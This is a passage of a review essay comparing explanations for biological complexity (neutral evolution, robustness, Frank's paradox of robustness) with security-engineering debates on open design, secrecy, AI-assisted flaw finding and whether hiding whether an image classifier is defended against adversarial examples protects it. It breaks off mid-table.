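*Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) provides the most direct experimental evidence for a neutral increase in complexity. The experiment concerned a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells, which makes some compartments acidic. Part of the pump is a rotating ring of proteins. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals and most other organisms whose cells have nuclei, but three in fungi (Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16), and yeast needs all three. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of fungi, which lived roughly 800 million years ago.

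To find out what the duplication changed, Finnigan and colleagues compared 139 present-day versions of the ring proteins, worked out their family tree and calculated the most probable ancestral sequences. They then synthesised the ancestral genes and put them into yeast that lacked some of its own ring genes. Such yeast cannot grow in high calcium, so growth showed that the ancestral protein had restored the pump.

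The ancestor from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11, and it partly made up for the loss of both. Together with the ancestral form of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that had lost all three modern proteins. Of its two descendants from just after the duplication, one could replace only Vma3 and the other only Vma11.

The researchers then tied each ancestral protein to one side of Vma16 or the other, which fixed its place in the ring. The older protein worked on both sides, but each descendant worked on only one. Between them, the descendants had undergone 56 single changes to their amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Finnigan and colleagues introduced some of these changes into the older protein. One alone stopped it from doing the job of Vma3, and another greatly reduced its ability to do the job of Vma11. So the fungal ring could have come to need a third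 protein because each copy lost a different ability. Mutations that damage an ability are far more common than mutations that create one.

Laboratory growth tests can miss small advantages, and Finnigan and colleagues allow that specialisation may have increased fitness. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, accepts that nobody can rule out a subtle benefit but considers neutrality the most justifiable default. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that resemble the fungal one. We would expect this repetition if damaging mutations make this route easy, but also if specialised proteins work slightly better. Later imaging found more proteins in the ring than the six Finnigan and colleagues assumed, but this does not affect the argument.

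Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe a similar reconstruction that led to the opposite conclusion for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Pairing two units may have been neutral, but joining two pairs immediately made the four units cooperate in a useful way.

The fungal ring became more complex without becoming more robust. The cell needed two genes to build the ring before the duplication and now needs three, so the pump has one more gene it can't work without. A ring with three kinds of protein also isn't much harder to understand than a ring with two. If neutral changes make organisms hard to understand, they must do so by accumulating in large numbers. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) extends the theory to behaviour, where accumulated neutral changes might be an alternative explanation to Del Giudice's defences.

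### Robustness to noise and "robust yet fragile" systems

Neutral evolution explains why useless complexity might persist, but much of an organism's complexity seems useful. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, argue that it mostly exists to keep organisms working when conditions vary, an idea they had been developing since 2002. An organism needs relatively little machinery to perform a function in ideal conditions. They compare this to clothing. A garment made of paper, which is little more than a random mat of fibres, will do on a calm, dry day if its wearer hardly moves. Spinning, weaving and sewing the fibres adds several layers of organisation, which mainly help the garment withstand weather and movement.

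An amplifier shows the idea in its simplest mathematical form. Let r be the input, A the factor by which the amplifier multiplies it, and n the noise it adds. A feedback component multiplies the output z by C and adds the result to the input, so

z = A(r + Cz) + n, which gives z = (Ar + n) / (1 − AC).

Powerful amplifiers are imprecise, so suppose that A could be anything from 100 to 1,000. With C = −0.1, the output is between 9.1 and 9.9 times the input, so a tenfold uncertainty in A becomes an uncertainty of about 9% in the output. The noise also shrinks by a factor of at least 11. The feedback is there only to make an unreliable part reliable, so a perfect amplifier that multiplied by exactly ten would not need it.

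Engineers call this arrangement robust yet fragile because it tolerates some disturbances very well through a mechanism whose own failure would be serious. If the feedback stops, the output jumps from about ten times the input to between 100 and 1,000 times. If C becomes slightly positive, for example 0.009 when A is 100, the output is 1,000 times the input and the noise grows tenfold.

Doyle and Csete also maintain that the most robust mechanisms are the most cryptic. An investigator who replaced the amplifier with one twice as strong would see almost no change and might conclude that its strength hardly mattered. They would discover the feedback only by pushing the device beyond what it tolerates or by interfering with the feedback itself. Salathé and Soyer's simulated networks would mislead a geneticist in the same way. On this account, robustness to noise is enough to make organisms hard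 to investigate, even without an adversary.

Doyle and Csete mention parasites as a drawback of robustness. Many complex systems use a few standard processes to turn many kinds of input into many kinds of output. Cells, for example, make all their proteins with the same machinery. These standard processes are the "knots" that Del Giudice expects parasites to attack. They make an organism adaptable, but viruses can take over the protein-making machinery, and addictive drugs can take over the brain's dopamine system. An organism's complexity could therefore have evolved to deal with something other than hijackers, leaving the organism hard to investigate but still easy to hijack.

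The amplifier shows that feedback can make a reliable device from an unreliable part. It is not evidence of how much of a cell's complexity arose this way, and Doyle and Csete rely mainly on analogies for that larger claim. They call it speculative but plausible that layered designs are necessary to balance robustness against efficiency.

### Why protected parts decay

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank also starts from robustness, but he asks what happens to the components of a robust system. The main example in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) is a receptor that has to respond to one kind of molecule and ignore similar ones. The wrong molecules fall off the receptor sooner than the right one, so the receptor can distinguish them by signalling only if a molecule is still attached after a delay. This mechanism is called kinetic proofreading.

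Let the delay be τ, in units of the average time that the right molecule stays attached, and suppose that wrong molecules fall off 1 + δ times as fast. The chance of still being attached after the delay is e^(−τ) for the right molecule and e^(−(1+δ)τ) for a wrong one, so the right molecule is e^(δτ) times as likely to cause a signal as a wrong one. This ratio is 7.4 both when δ = 2 and τ = 1 and when δ = 1 and τ = 2. A longer delay can therefore make up for a receptor that is worse at telling molecules apart, but the share of right molecules that cause a signal falls from 37% to 14%.

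When Frank let the delay and the receptor evolve together and made false signals increasingly harmful, the receptor ended up less discriminating than when he held the delay fixed. The longer delay had reduced the benefit of a good receptor, so selection favoured one that needed fewer resources. Harmful mutations in the receptor also mattered less and could accumulate, though Frank expects this to be a weaker effect. He uses the term "paradox of robustness" for this decline in a system's parts as the system becomes better protected against their failure.

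The protection then becomes difficult to remove because the parts have come to depend on it. Another protection may evolve on top, after which the layer below decays in turn. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, suggests that this could explain why so many influences act on each gene. Proteins attach near the gene, chemical marks and distant stretches of DNA change its activity, and RNA molecules interfere with later steps. He thinks no engineer would design a control system that is so difficult to understand and adjust.

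Constructive neutral evolution also makes complexity hard to reverse, but through drift in the parts, whereas in Frank's model selection favours parts that use fewer resources. The two processes can work together. For example, the protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold, which makes some of their mutations harmless. Those mutations can then spread by drift, making the cell more dependent on Hsp90.

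Frank regards the logic as certain but its importance as an open question. He has found it hard to identify clear biological examples, because he would need to trace when a protection first appeared and how the parts beneath it changed. His best case comes from computer storage. Engineers once made individual hard drives very reliable. After they learned to spread partly duplicated data over many drives, one failure did little harm, so they could buy cheaper drives that failed more often. For biology, he proposes evolving microbes in the laboratory to see whether a new protection makes the protected trait decay, and comparing related species to see what happened to older regulatory mechanisms when a new one appeared.

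Parasites could also set off Frank's process. A host under attack might gain a new immune defence, after which its older defences would decay and become impossible to discard. The parasites would have made the immune system more complex but, unlike in defensive complexity, the complexity itself would not stop them.

### The case that biology is readable

In *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, the AI researcher Wentworth (2019) argues that organisms are easier to understand than they look. Chastain and colleagues, Doyle and Csete, and Frank, by contrast, all try to explain why organisms are hard to understand. Wentworth begins with a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and asked an engineer what it did. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it to be understood. Wentworth once took the same view of organisms,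 but changed his mind partly because of a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon.

Alon's main evidence concerns network motifs, small patterns of connection that occur much more often than expected by chance. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off, including the genes for other transcription factors. Alon examined a network of these interactions with 424 nodes and 519 connections, and it contains 40 self-regulating loops. If each connection ended at a random node, it would have a 1 in 424 chance of returning to its starting point, so the expected number of loops would be about 519/424, or 1.2.

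The other motif that stands out is the feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z. There are about 424³ ways to choose X, Y and Z in order, and in a random network each of the three necessary connections exists with probability 519/424². The expected number of loops is therefore (519/424)³, or about 1.8, whereas the real network has 42.

| Pattern | Expected in a random network | Found in *E. coli* |
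|---|---|---|
| Self-regulating loop | 1.2 ± 1.1 | 40 |
| Feed-forward loop | 1.7 ± 1.3 | 42 |

Chance does not explain gaps this large, but the random network is a weak comparison. In a real cell, a few transcription factors control many genes, and this alone would produce more feed-forward loops than a random network with evenly spread connections. It is also unclear why the loops are common. *Structural Discrimination of Robustness in Transcriptional Feedforward Loops for Pattern Formation* leaves open whether selection favoured one type of feed-forward loop for its robustness or whether the loop is a by-product of selection on larger networks.

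Wentworth's stronger argument is that only a few designs work robustly, so evolution keeps arriving at them. For example, a cell may have to measure a signal outside it when the number of receptors on its surface varies by chance. If receptors only activated a messenger inside the cell, 20% more receptors would have the same effect as a 20% stronger signal. The cell can avoid this error if receptors holding a signal molecule activate the messenger and empty receptors deactivate it. With R receptors, of which a fraction p hold a signal molecule, the activation rate is proportional to Rp and the deactivation rate to R(1 − p). R cancels out, so the balance between active and inactive messenger depends on p/(1 − p). Deactivation therefore makes the measurement robust to the number of receptors, though it can look wasteful. Kinetic proofreading, which both immune cells and ribosomes use, can look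 wasteful too. Wentworth also describes a computer search for chemical systems that could reliably lay out an animal's body. Only tiny regions of the possible settings worked, and all of them used much the same mechanism.

One of Alon's examples includes something close to an adversary. The pancreas keeps blood glucose steady by adjusting the number of its beta cells, which release insulin. These cells multiply when glucose is high and die off when it is low. A mutant cell that wrongly sensed high glucose would keep multiplying and could take over the tissue. Beta cells also die when they sense very high glucose, which eliminates most such mutants. However, this means very high glucose can also kill healthy beta cells, which raises glucose further and leads to type 2 diabetes. The defence against mutants makes the system more complicated and more fragile, but the system can still be explained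 in a paragraph.

Doyle and Csete's claim that robust mechanisms are cryptic is compatible with Wentworth's view, although the two seem to conflict. The feedback in the amplifier, like Chastain and colleagues' n-signal rules, is hard to detect from outside but easy to understand once found.

A reader of the review objected that textbooks contain only the mechanisms that researchers understand, and that the rest of biology might be far more opaque, especially processes like those that let a mathematician invent a new field. Another reader added that the same bias affects each example, since databases record only the connections that researchers have detected, and loops and tangled connections are harder to detect. Wentworth replied to the first objection that biology will have unexplained systems until it is finished, so their existence is only weak evidence that they cannot be explained.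 He accepted that some systems really are opaque, such as those that cryptographers design, but said he had often declared systems in various fields hopelessly opaque and had usually been wrong.

That reply justifies optimism about biology in general more than about any particular part of it. Wentworth says that the main evidence about a particular system is whether people have tried and failed to understand it, and how hard they tried. Immunologists have tried very hard, so Chastain and colleagues can still cite the difficulties immunologists have had as evidence. Understanding the motifs is also only a beginning, because a person could know what all 42 feed-forward loops do and still be unable to predict how a cell with about 4,500 kinds of protein will respond to a new drug.

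### How to tell the explanations apart

If adversaries made organisms complex, pathways that pathogens often tamper with should be more complex than similar pathways that pathogens leave alone. A fair comparison would match the pathways for age, number of genes and number of other functions. It would also match them for how intensively scientists have studied them, because well-studied pathways have more known connections.

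Frankenstein, Alon and Cohen (2006), in *The immune-body cytokine network defines a social architecture of cell interactions*, made a looser comparison. Using two cytokine databases, they drew an arrow from one cell type to another if the first releases a cytokine that the second responds to. Among 14 types of immune cell there were 111 arrows out of a possible 182, a density of 0.61. Among 15 other types, including skin, bone and fat cells, there were 84 out of 210, a density of 0.40. Both networks were denser than all 113 others they were compared with, most of which were well below 0.2. The nervous system of *C. elegans* had a density of 0.03.

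The paper reports a density of 0.30 for signals between immune cells and the other cells. That figure counts pairs within each group as possible connections, although the network excludes them by definition. Counting only pairs that cross between the groups, 223 of 420 possible directed connections exist, a density of 0.53. Dense signalling is therefore not limited to signals among immune cells.

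The difference between 0.61 and 0.40 is in the direction that defensive complexity predicts, but it could easily have other causes. Frankenstein and colleagues say that the data on non-immune cells are probably incomplete. They also merged 2,461 individual signals into 418 arrows, so one shared cytokine counts as much as twenty. They did not compare how often pathogens attack each network, and they interpret the connections between the networks mainly as a way to heal wounds and maintain the body.

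Density is also a poor measure of protection. In a dense network, a virus that imitates one cytokine may reach many types of cell at once, which makes that cytokine a better target. Counting connections doesn't show whether tampering with only some of the signals harms the pathogen. To find out, researchers would have to alter one signal, then two, then more, and measure how well the pathogen does each time.

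Even a matched comparison would leave one confound. Immune pathways face infections that differ in kind, place and severity, so robustness to varying conditions could also make them more complex than other pathways. Researchers could use Finnigan and colleagues' method to reconstruct older, simpler versions of an immune pathway, put them into present-day cells or animals, and test them with and without pathogens. These tests could help distinguish the explanations, which predict different results.

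| Explanation | Where complexity should be greatest | How the older version should perform |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral evolution | In species with small populations | About as well as the modern one |
| Robustness to noise | Where conditions vary most | Worse when conditions vary, even without pathogens |
| Paradox of robustness | Where protections have built up in layers | Its individual parts should work better than modern parts tested alone |
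| Defensive complexity | Where pathogens tamper with signals | Well until a pathogen tampers with it |

Testing the last row would require a long experiment. Today's pathogens have adapted to today's signals, so an ancient signal might at first resist them only because it is unfamiliar. Pathogens would have to evolve alongside both the ancient and modern signals for many generations, and defensive complexity predicts that they would evolve to exploit the ancient one much sooner.

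## Secrecy, simplicity and open design in security engineering

Security engineers choose how complicated a system will be and how much of it to publish. Most prefer simple mechanisms and open design, the rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a secret key is public. In Chastain and colleagues' model, by contrast, complexity protects the host. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because outsiders look for flaws in software and report them, and nobody does this for a host.

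### Locks and keys

Open design goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote his rule that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. An army gives the same system to many units, so the enemy will probably capture a copy eventually. If only the key is secret, the army can change the key, but if the method is secret too, it has to design a new system and issue it to every unit.

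The mathematician Claude Shannon put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) compares the system to a lock. A thief who knows how the lock works still can't get in without the right key. Shannon also assumed that the enemy had unlimited computing power, which the one-time pad can withstand. The cryptographers Diffie and Hellman later assumed a more realistic attacker with limited computing power. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Open design still relies on a secret key, but the key is short, random and easy to replace.

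### Why engineers want simple designs

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made open design one of eight principles for protecting computers. Another was economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. According to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a simpler design is easier to test and validate. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations to check, while one with thirty has more than a billion. Testing matters especially for protection because a flaw that gives access to the wrong person doesn't affect authorized users, so nobody notices it in normal use. Simplicity also supports open design, since outsiders can check a published design only if they can understand it.

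In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), the security engineer Ross Anderson gives another reason to distrust growing programs. He starts from the observation that for a large program to run 100,000 hours between failures on average, its makers must test it for at least that long. The chance that a test makes the program fail falls roughly as K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the code's initial quality.

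New code causes most of the failures because it has had little testing. Suppose that code tested for t months fails at a rate of K/t, where K is proportional to the amount of code. If 90% of a program has had ten years of testing and the other 10% has had one month, the old code contributes 90/120 = 0.75 to the failure rate and the new code contributes 10/1 = 10, or 93% of the total. If a company keeps adding code fast enough, the program never becomes more dependable, however many flaws the company fixes. These results come from a model, not a count of vulnerabilities in simple and complex programs, and they are a better argument against growth than against tangled logic.

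This objection applies only partly to defensive complexity, because its rules are compact. But Chastain and colleagues assume that every logic gate works perfectly, whereas software attackers look for mistakes in the gates. If each gate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exploitable mistake, the chance of at least one would rise from 1.9% with ten signals to 5.7% with thirty, while the minimum wait in their example would rise about a millionfold. That trade-off favors the host. Most software complexity offers a worse one, because it comes from added features, which give attackers more places to look without creating a valley they must cross.

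### The case for secrecy

An attacker who doesn't know how a system works has to find out first, and people rely on this obstacle every day. As Pavlovic points out, a child-proof lock usually has no key and works only because a toddler doesn't understand it. DVD encryption was similar. Every disc had to carry its own key so that players could show the film, so the protection depended on viewers not knowing where to look. Most viewers never learned, but programmers who wanted to play DVDs on Linux computers worked it out. The cipher was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by trial and error within 18 seconds.

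Secrecy can also delay attackers. Anderson notes that when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can read Linux's public code to see whether the attack applies there. To try it on Windows, whose code Microsoft keeps private, the attacker may first have to build test cases and special tools.

Companies have other reasons to prefer secrecy, such as hiding flaws and protecting their products from competitors. Park and Park quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2004 that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and leave them unfixed until researchers began routinely publishing them. Secrecy may therefore slow attackers but also make owners less likely to fix flaws.

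### Why closing the code may make no difference

Anderson's main argument is that, under ideal conditions, closing the code hinders attackers and testers by the same factor, and the two effects cancel. Let bug i make a random test fail with probability Eᵢ. If the makers fix each bug as soon as a test reveals it, the chance that bug i is still there after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). The chance that the next test fails is the sum over all the bugs:

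E = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t.

(The sum in his main text omits the factor Eᵢ, but his appendix includes it.) The result is K/t because bugs much more frequent than 1/t are mostly gone by then, while much rarer ones hardly ever cause a failure. The remaining failures come mainly from bugs that appear about once in t tests.

Now suppose that closing the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If testers had already done their work with access to the code, and only the attackers lacked it, each attempt by an attacker would succeed with probability K/(λt). The owner would be λ times safer. But if the testers lacked the code too, they would have done only 1/λ as much effective testing, and the sum would become

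Σ (Eᵢ/λ) e^(−Eᵢt/λ) ≈ K/t.

The failure rate is the same as for open code. For example, if λ is 5, a bug that used to appear after 10 minutes takes 50 minutes, but 10,000 hours of testing still produces a program that runs for about 10,000 hours between failures.

A company's own staff can read the code even when outsiders can't, so the company should keep some advantage, but in the model this advantage is usually temporary. Suppose 50 employees test a program for six months with access to the code, and then 20,000 outsiders test it for six months without access to the code. Even if λ is 100, an attacker's chance of success is only about 20% lower than if everyone had always had the code. After five years of outside testing, the difference is about 2%. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, which would make the advantage negligible almost from the start.

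If secrecy slows attackers by a factor a and testers by a factor b, the same calculation gives the attackers' chance of success as (b/a) × K/t. Secrecy therefore helps when it slows attackers more than testers, and does harm when the reverse is true.

### What upsets the balance

The benefits of openness to attackers and defenders cancel out only if a system has many independent bugs, people discover them at random, and the makers fix them at once. None of these conditions holds exactly. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. He also notes that most network attacks at the time exploited already published flaws for which a fix was available. In such cases, finding flaws faster helps attackers more than it helps the many users who haven't installed the fix.

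Flaws can also resemble one another, so that finding one leads to the rest. Banks protect the PINs for cash machines with special processors. These had no known attacks for about twenty years, mainly because few people outside the payment industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, which made the technology largely ineffective.

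Bugs that are very hard to find favour the attacker whether the code is open or closed. In a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having already fixed the one the attacker uses is about 0.1%. This is also why simplicity matters so much to engineers, because removing features removes bugs that no realistic amount of testing would find.

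One of Anderson's comparisons is less convincing. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. The model would predict similar counts for two systems of similar age and initial quality, because K/t is the chance of failure per test. Ten times as many users run ten times as many tests, each a tenth as likely to reveal a bug, so the yearly count doesn't change. Anderson instead reasons that the extra testing should have made Windows 10 to 20 times as reliable, so Linux must have had better code or better testers.

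### Who bothers to examine a closed system

Anderson's model takes the number of testers and attackers as given, while Park and Park let each hacker choose one system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them and usually gain more from success. A hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on skill and on the number of rivals examining the same system. Examining a closed system costs extra.

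Suppose fewer rivals examine the closed system, so a hacker is 40 percentage points more likely to be first there, but examining it reduces the hacker's payoff by 3 units. Before this reduction, a bad hacker who would gain 10 units from success expects 4 more units from the closed system, and so chooses it. A good hacker who would gain 5 expects only 2 more and chooses the open system. The same reduction therefore drives away more good hackers than bad ones.

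Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be the first to break into any closed system than into any open one. This can fail with only two hackers, because both may prefer to compete over the open system if examining the closed one costs more than half of what a bad hacker would gain. Nobody then examines the closed system. This becomes unlikely as the number of hackers grows. If many hackers choose independently and five are expected to target a system on average, the chance that nobody does is about 0.7%.

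The theorem gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and it holds only if at least a few good hackers can examine an open system without effort. The model also treats all players as outsiders, so a company with excellent testers of its own could do better than the model suggests. Evidence from real systems would help, but researchers can't observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. Anderson suggests studying programs that have split into an open version and a closed one, which would be the closest thing to a fair comparison.

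### When disclosure helps

The legal scholar Peter Swire asked in 2004 why security experts reject secrecy when soldiers have always relied on it. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
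| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military and intelligence |

An army's plans belong in the bottom right. Publishing them would show the enemy where to strike, while the army's own units can learn of improvements through the chain of command. Widely used software is often in the top left because its defenders are scattered among many organisations. Nobody can inform all of them without also informing attackers, or order them all to install a repair.

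The difference also depends on how many times an attacker can try. A hidden pit may catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. Attackers can easily probe a firewall, a popular program or a cipher again and again, and they learn something each time, so secrecy about these systems soon stops protecting them. In a reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access to it. Companies that keep their AI models on their own servers are in a similar position.

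A parasite population is at the other extreme because it can try again with each new host. By this reasoning, secrecy alone would protect a host only briefly. But Swire's attackers learn even from failed attempts, whereas the parasites that fail in Chastain and colleagues' model pass nothing on to later parasites.

### Systems that are visible but hard to attack

Pavlovic looks for an engineering equivalent of this, a system whose code is open to everyone but whose weaknesses are very hard to work out. He measures the difficulty by the time needed to construct an attack, not the time needed to run it. He defines the logical distance D(S, A) from a system S to an attack A as the running time of the shortest program that can turn the code of S into the code of A. S is logically secure if this distance is large for every attack.

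His illustration uses the P ≠ NP conjecture, which states that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. Suppose that any successful attack on a bank account would also yield a proof of the conjecture. By 2011, nobody had found a proof, despite a $1,000,000 prize for one. A proof probably exists, so an attack may exist too, but the account would be safe as long as nobody could find the proof.

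The definition is difficult to use. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so engineers can't measure the distance for a real system. A slightly longer program may also run far faster, so an attack could be easy to find even when the distance is large. Pavlovic concedes that his simplified version ignores this. The protection would also shrink as attackers became better at reasoning, even if their computers became no faster.

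Program obfuscation aims to rewrite a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to read and nobody can recover the original. Unlike evolved complexity, it leaves the owner with a readable version. Diffie and Hellman suggested building a secret key into an encryption program and publishing an obfuscated copy, so that anyone could encrypt a message but nobody could extract the key.

Obfuscating a program is harder than encrypting a file because the obfuscated program still has to run. Pavlovic reports a proof that some programs can't perform their function without disclosing their code, so no method can obfuscate every program perfectly. The proof doesn't rule out methods that hide less or that work on particular programs. He also observes that reverse engineering, or working out a program's design from a finished copy, is usually effective enough that owners shouldn't count on it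 being difficult.

Defenders can gain by learning about their attackers as well as by hiding from them. Pavlovic illustrates this with a game in which two players push at each other's borders with equal force, and each can see the other's next move only within the area their own territory surrounds. A defender who holds a compact fort ends up surrounded, so the attacker can see where the wall is weakest. A defender who gives up a little ground can instead draw the attacker in and see the attacker's moves. This defender eventually wins if there is enough ground to give up and the attacker keeps taking the bait. A clever attacker might not take it, but security researchers already use the same idea when they set up decoy computers to study intruders.

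### Random differences between copies

Engineers can also make each copy of a program different. Many attacks corrupt a program's memory and then make it jump to instructions at a particular address. Address-space randomisation puts the program's parts at different addresses on each machine or each time it starts. With 65,536 equally likely positions, an attacker's guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which may alert its owner. Instruction-set randomisation scrambles a program's instructions with a random key and unscrambles them just before they run, so any instructions an attacker has inserted come out as nonsense.

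These methods are compatible with open design because everyone can know how the randomisation works, and only the random choice has to be secret. The randomisation resembles the individual signatures that Del Giudice imagines for brains, but it is easier to arrange because the computer can apply the same random choice wherever it is needed. The protection fails if another flaw lets the attacker read the address or the key.

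A third method, the N-variant system, needs no secret. It runs several versions of a program, each built differently, on the same input, and a monitor compares their behaviour. If an input takes over one version, the others behave differently and the monitor stops the system. An attacker has to subvert every version at once, even though the defence, like the n-signal rules, is easy to read. Running several versions takes several times as much computing as running one.

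Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues compare these methods in *Challenges in cybersecurity* with immune systems, which use variation much more widely. Each person has billions of immune cells with randomly generated receptors, and MHC proteins differ between people, so a mutation that hides a parasite in one host may expose it in the next. Computer companies, however, have strong economic reasons to sell everyone the same product, so an attack that works on one copy often works on millions. Users of uncommon operating systems get some protection because attackers prefer larger targets.

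Immune systems also suggest how to protect communication among many separate defenders when an adversary could insert false messages. A group of immune cells can respond to the total of many cells' signals, where the amount each cell releases varies widely at random. A false signal from one cell then hardly affects the total. Engineers could easily copy this rule, and its users could understand it without being able to predict any single signal.

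Schrom and colleagues list as an open question whether defensive complexity is ever advantageous, even though one of them, Bergstrom, co-wrote the 2012 proposal. They point out that neutral evolution or Frank's paradox of robustness could also add layers of defence, and that software might become complicated in the same ways. Engineers rarely redesign a system from scratch, since new versions have to work with old ones and reusing parts is cheaper. A program may therefore be tangled only because its makers kept adding to it.

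### AI systems that find flaws

In 2026 AI systems became a serious factor in the debate over closed code. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That includes systems whose makers keep much of their code private.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two abilities that such reports often combine. On about fifteen tests that mostly measure the second, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But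 the companies using the model were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

In terms of Anderson's model, these systems greatly increase the amount of testing. One security company reported getting a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. If AI can also work out what a compiled program does without its source code, it reduces λ, the factor by which closing the code slows everyone down. Closed code would then behave increasingly like open code. Some evaluations already withhold the source code. For example, OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench asks models to break into web applications without seeing the code or a description of the flaw.

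Secrecy might still help a company that searches its own code thoroughly before releasing a program. Only the company's AI would have the source, so attackers would be slower by whatever remains of λ. Researchers could measure what remains by running the same model on the same programs with and without the source. A company that keeps its code closed without searching it would make it harder for outsiders to help and easier for attackers with AI to break in.

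Repairs may matter more than secrecy in either case. Park and Park describe a growing backlog of reported flaws, because people still have to check them, handle difficult cases and release reliable fixes. Anderson's cancellation assumes that every discovery leads to an immediate repair, so attackers gain an advantage as the backlog grows. Park and Park suggest that good hackers might also become less willing to report flaws that nobody fixes, which would strengthen their argument against closed systems.

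Years of open scrutiny seem to leave less for AI to find. Anyone, including attackers, can read the code of curl, an open program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview, one of the strongest flaw-finding models of the time, examined it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This is only one program, and the low count could partly reflect how good the earlier AI tools were.

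## Whether hiding a machine learning model protects it

In Anderson's model, closing a program's code slows attackers and testers equally, and the two effects cancel. Machine learning models may be different because their weaknesses are harder to repair than software bugs. A programmer can remove a reported bug, but training a neural network to resist adversarial examples only makes them less damaging. Outside scrutiny therefore helps a model's owner less, and secrecy might be more useful. Owners can hide much about a model, from its weights to the fact that it has a defence.

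### Attacks built on a substitute model

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much security an owner loses by disclosing only whether a model is defended. They assumed that the owner keeps the weights secret and prevents attackers from sending many trial inputs. An attacker can still make an adversarial example on a substitute (surrogate) model and submit it to the target. The owner chooses either an ordinary model or a defended one, which is trained or built to resist adversarial examples, and the attacker chooses which kind to use as the surrogate.

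The researchers gathered 181 working image classifiers. They used 18 as surrogates and attacked the other 163 with nine published attacks. Some of the models sort small CIFAR-10 images into 10 classes, and the rest sort larger ImageNet images into 1,000. The table gives the percentage of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogates in the table are of middling strength.

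| Target | No attack | Attack built on an undefended surrogate | Attack built on a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

On average, attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended, so it helps them to know whether the target is defended. But two of the weakest attacks did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they used an undefended surrogate.

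Defending a model matters much more than keeping the defence secret. On CIFAR-10, an owner who defends the model and discloses this (21.3%) does better than one who leaves it undefended and faces an attacker who wrongly assumes it is defended (26.8%). On ImageNet these two figures are almost equal, which gives the owner a reason to hide whether the model is defended.

Earlier evaluations of these attacks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a defended surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 17.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the best attack with an undefended surrogate.

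### Solving the game

Fenaux and colleagues treat the two choices as a game and compare two ways of playing it. In simultaneous play, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In leader-follower play, or a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. An owner who hides whether the model is defended plays the simultaneous game, and an owner who announces it plays as the leader. The difference between the two results is how much the owner loses by disclosing.

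The figures below are the percentages of pictures that the target model misclassifies under one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet. A higher figure means a more successful attack.

| | Owner leaves the model undefended | Owner defends the model |
|---|---|---|
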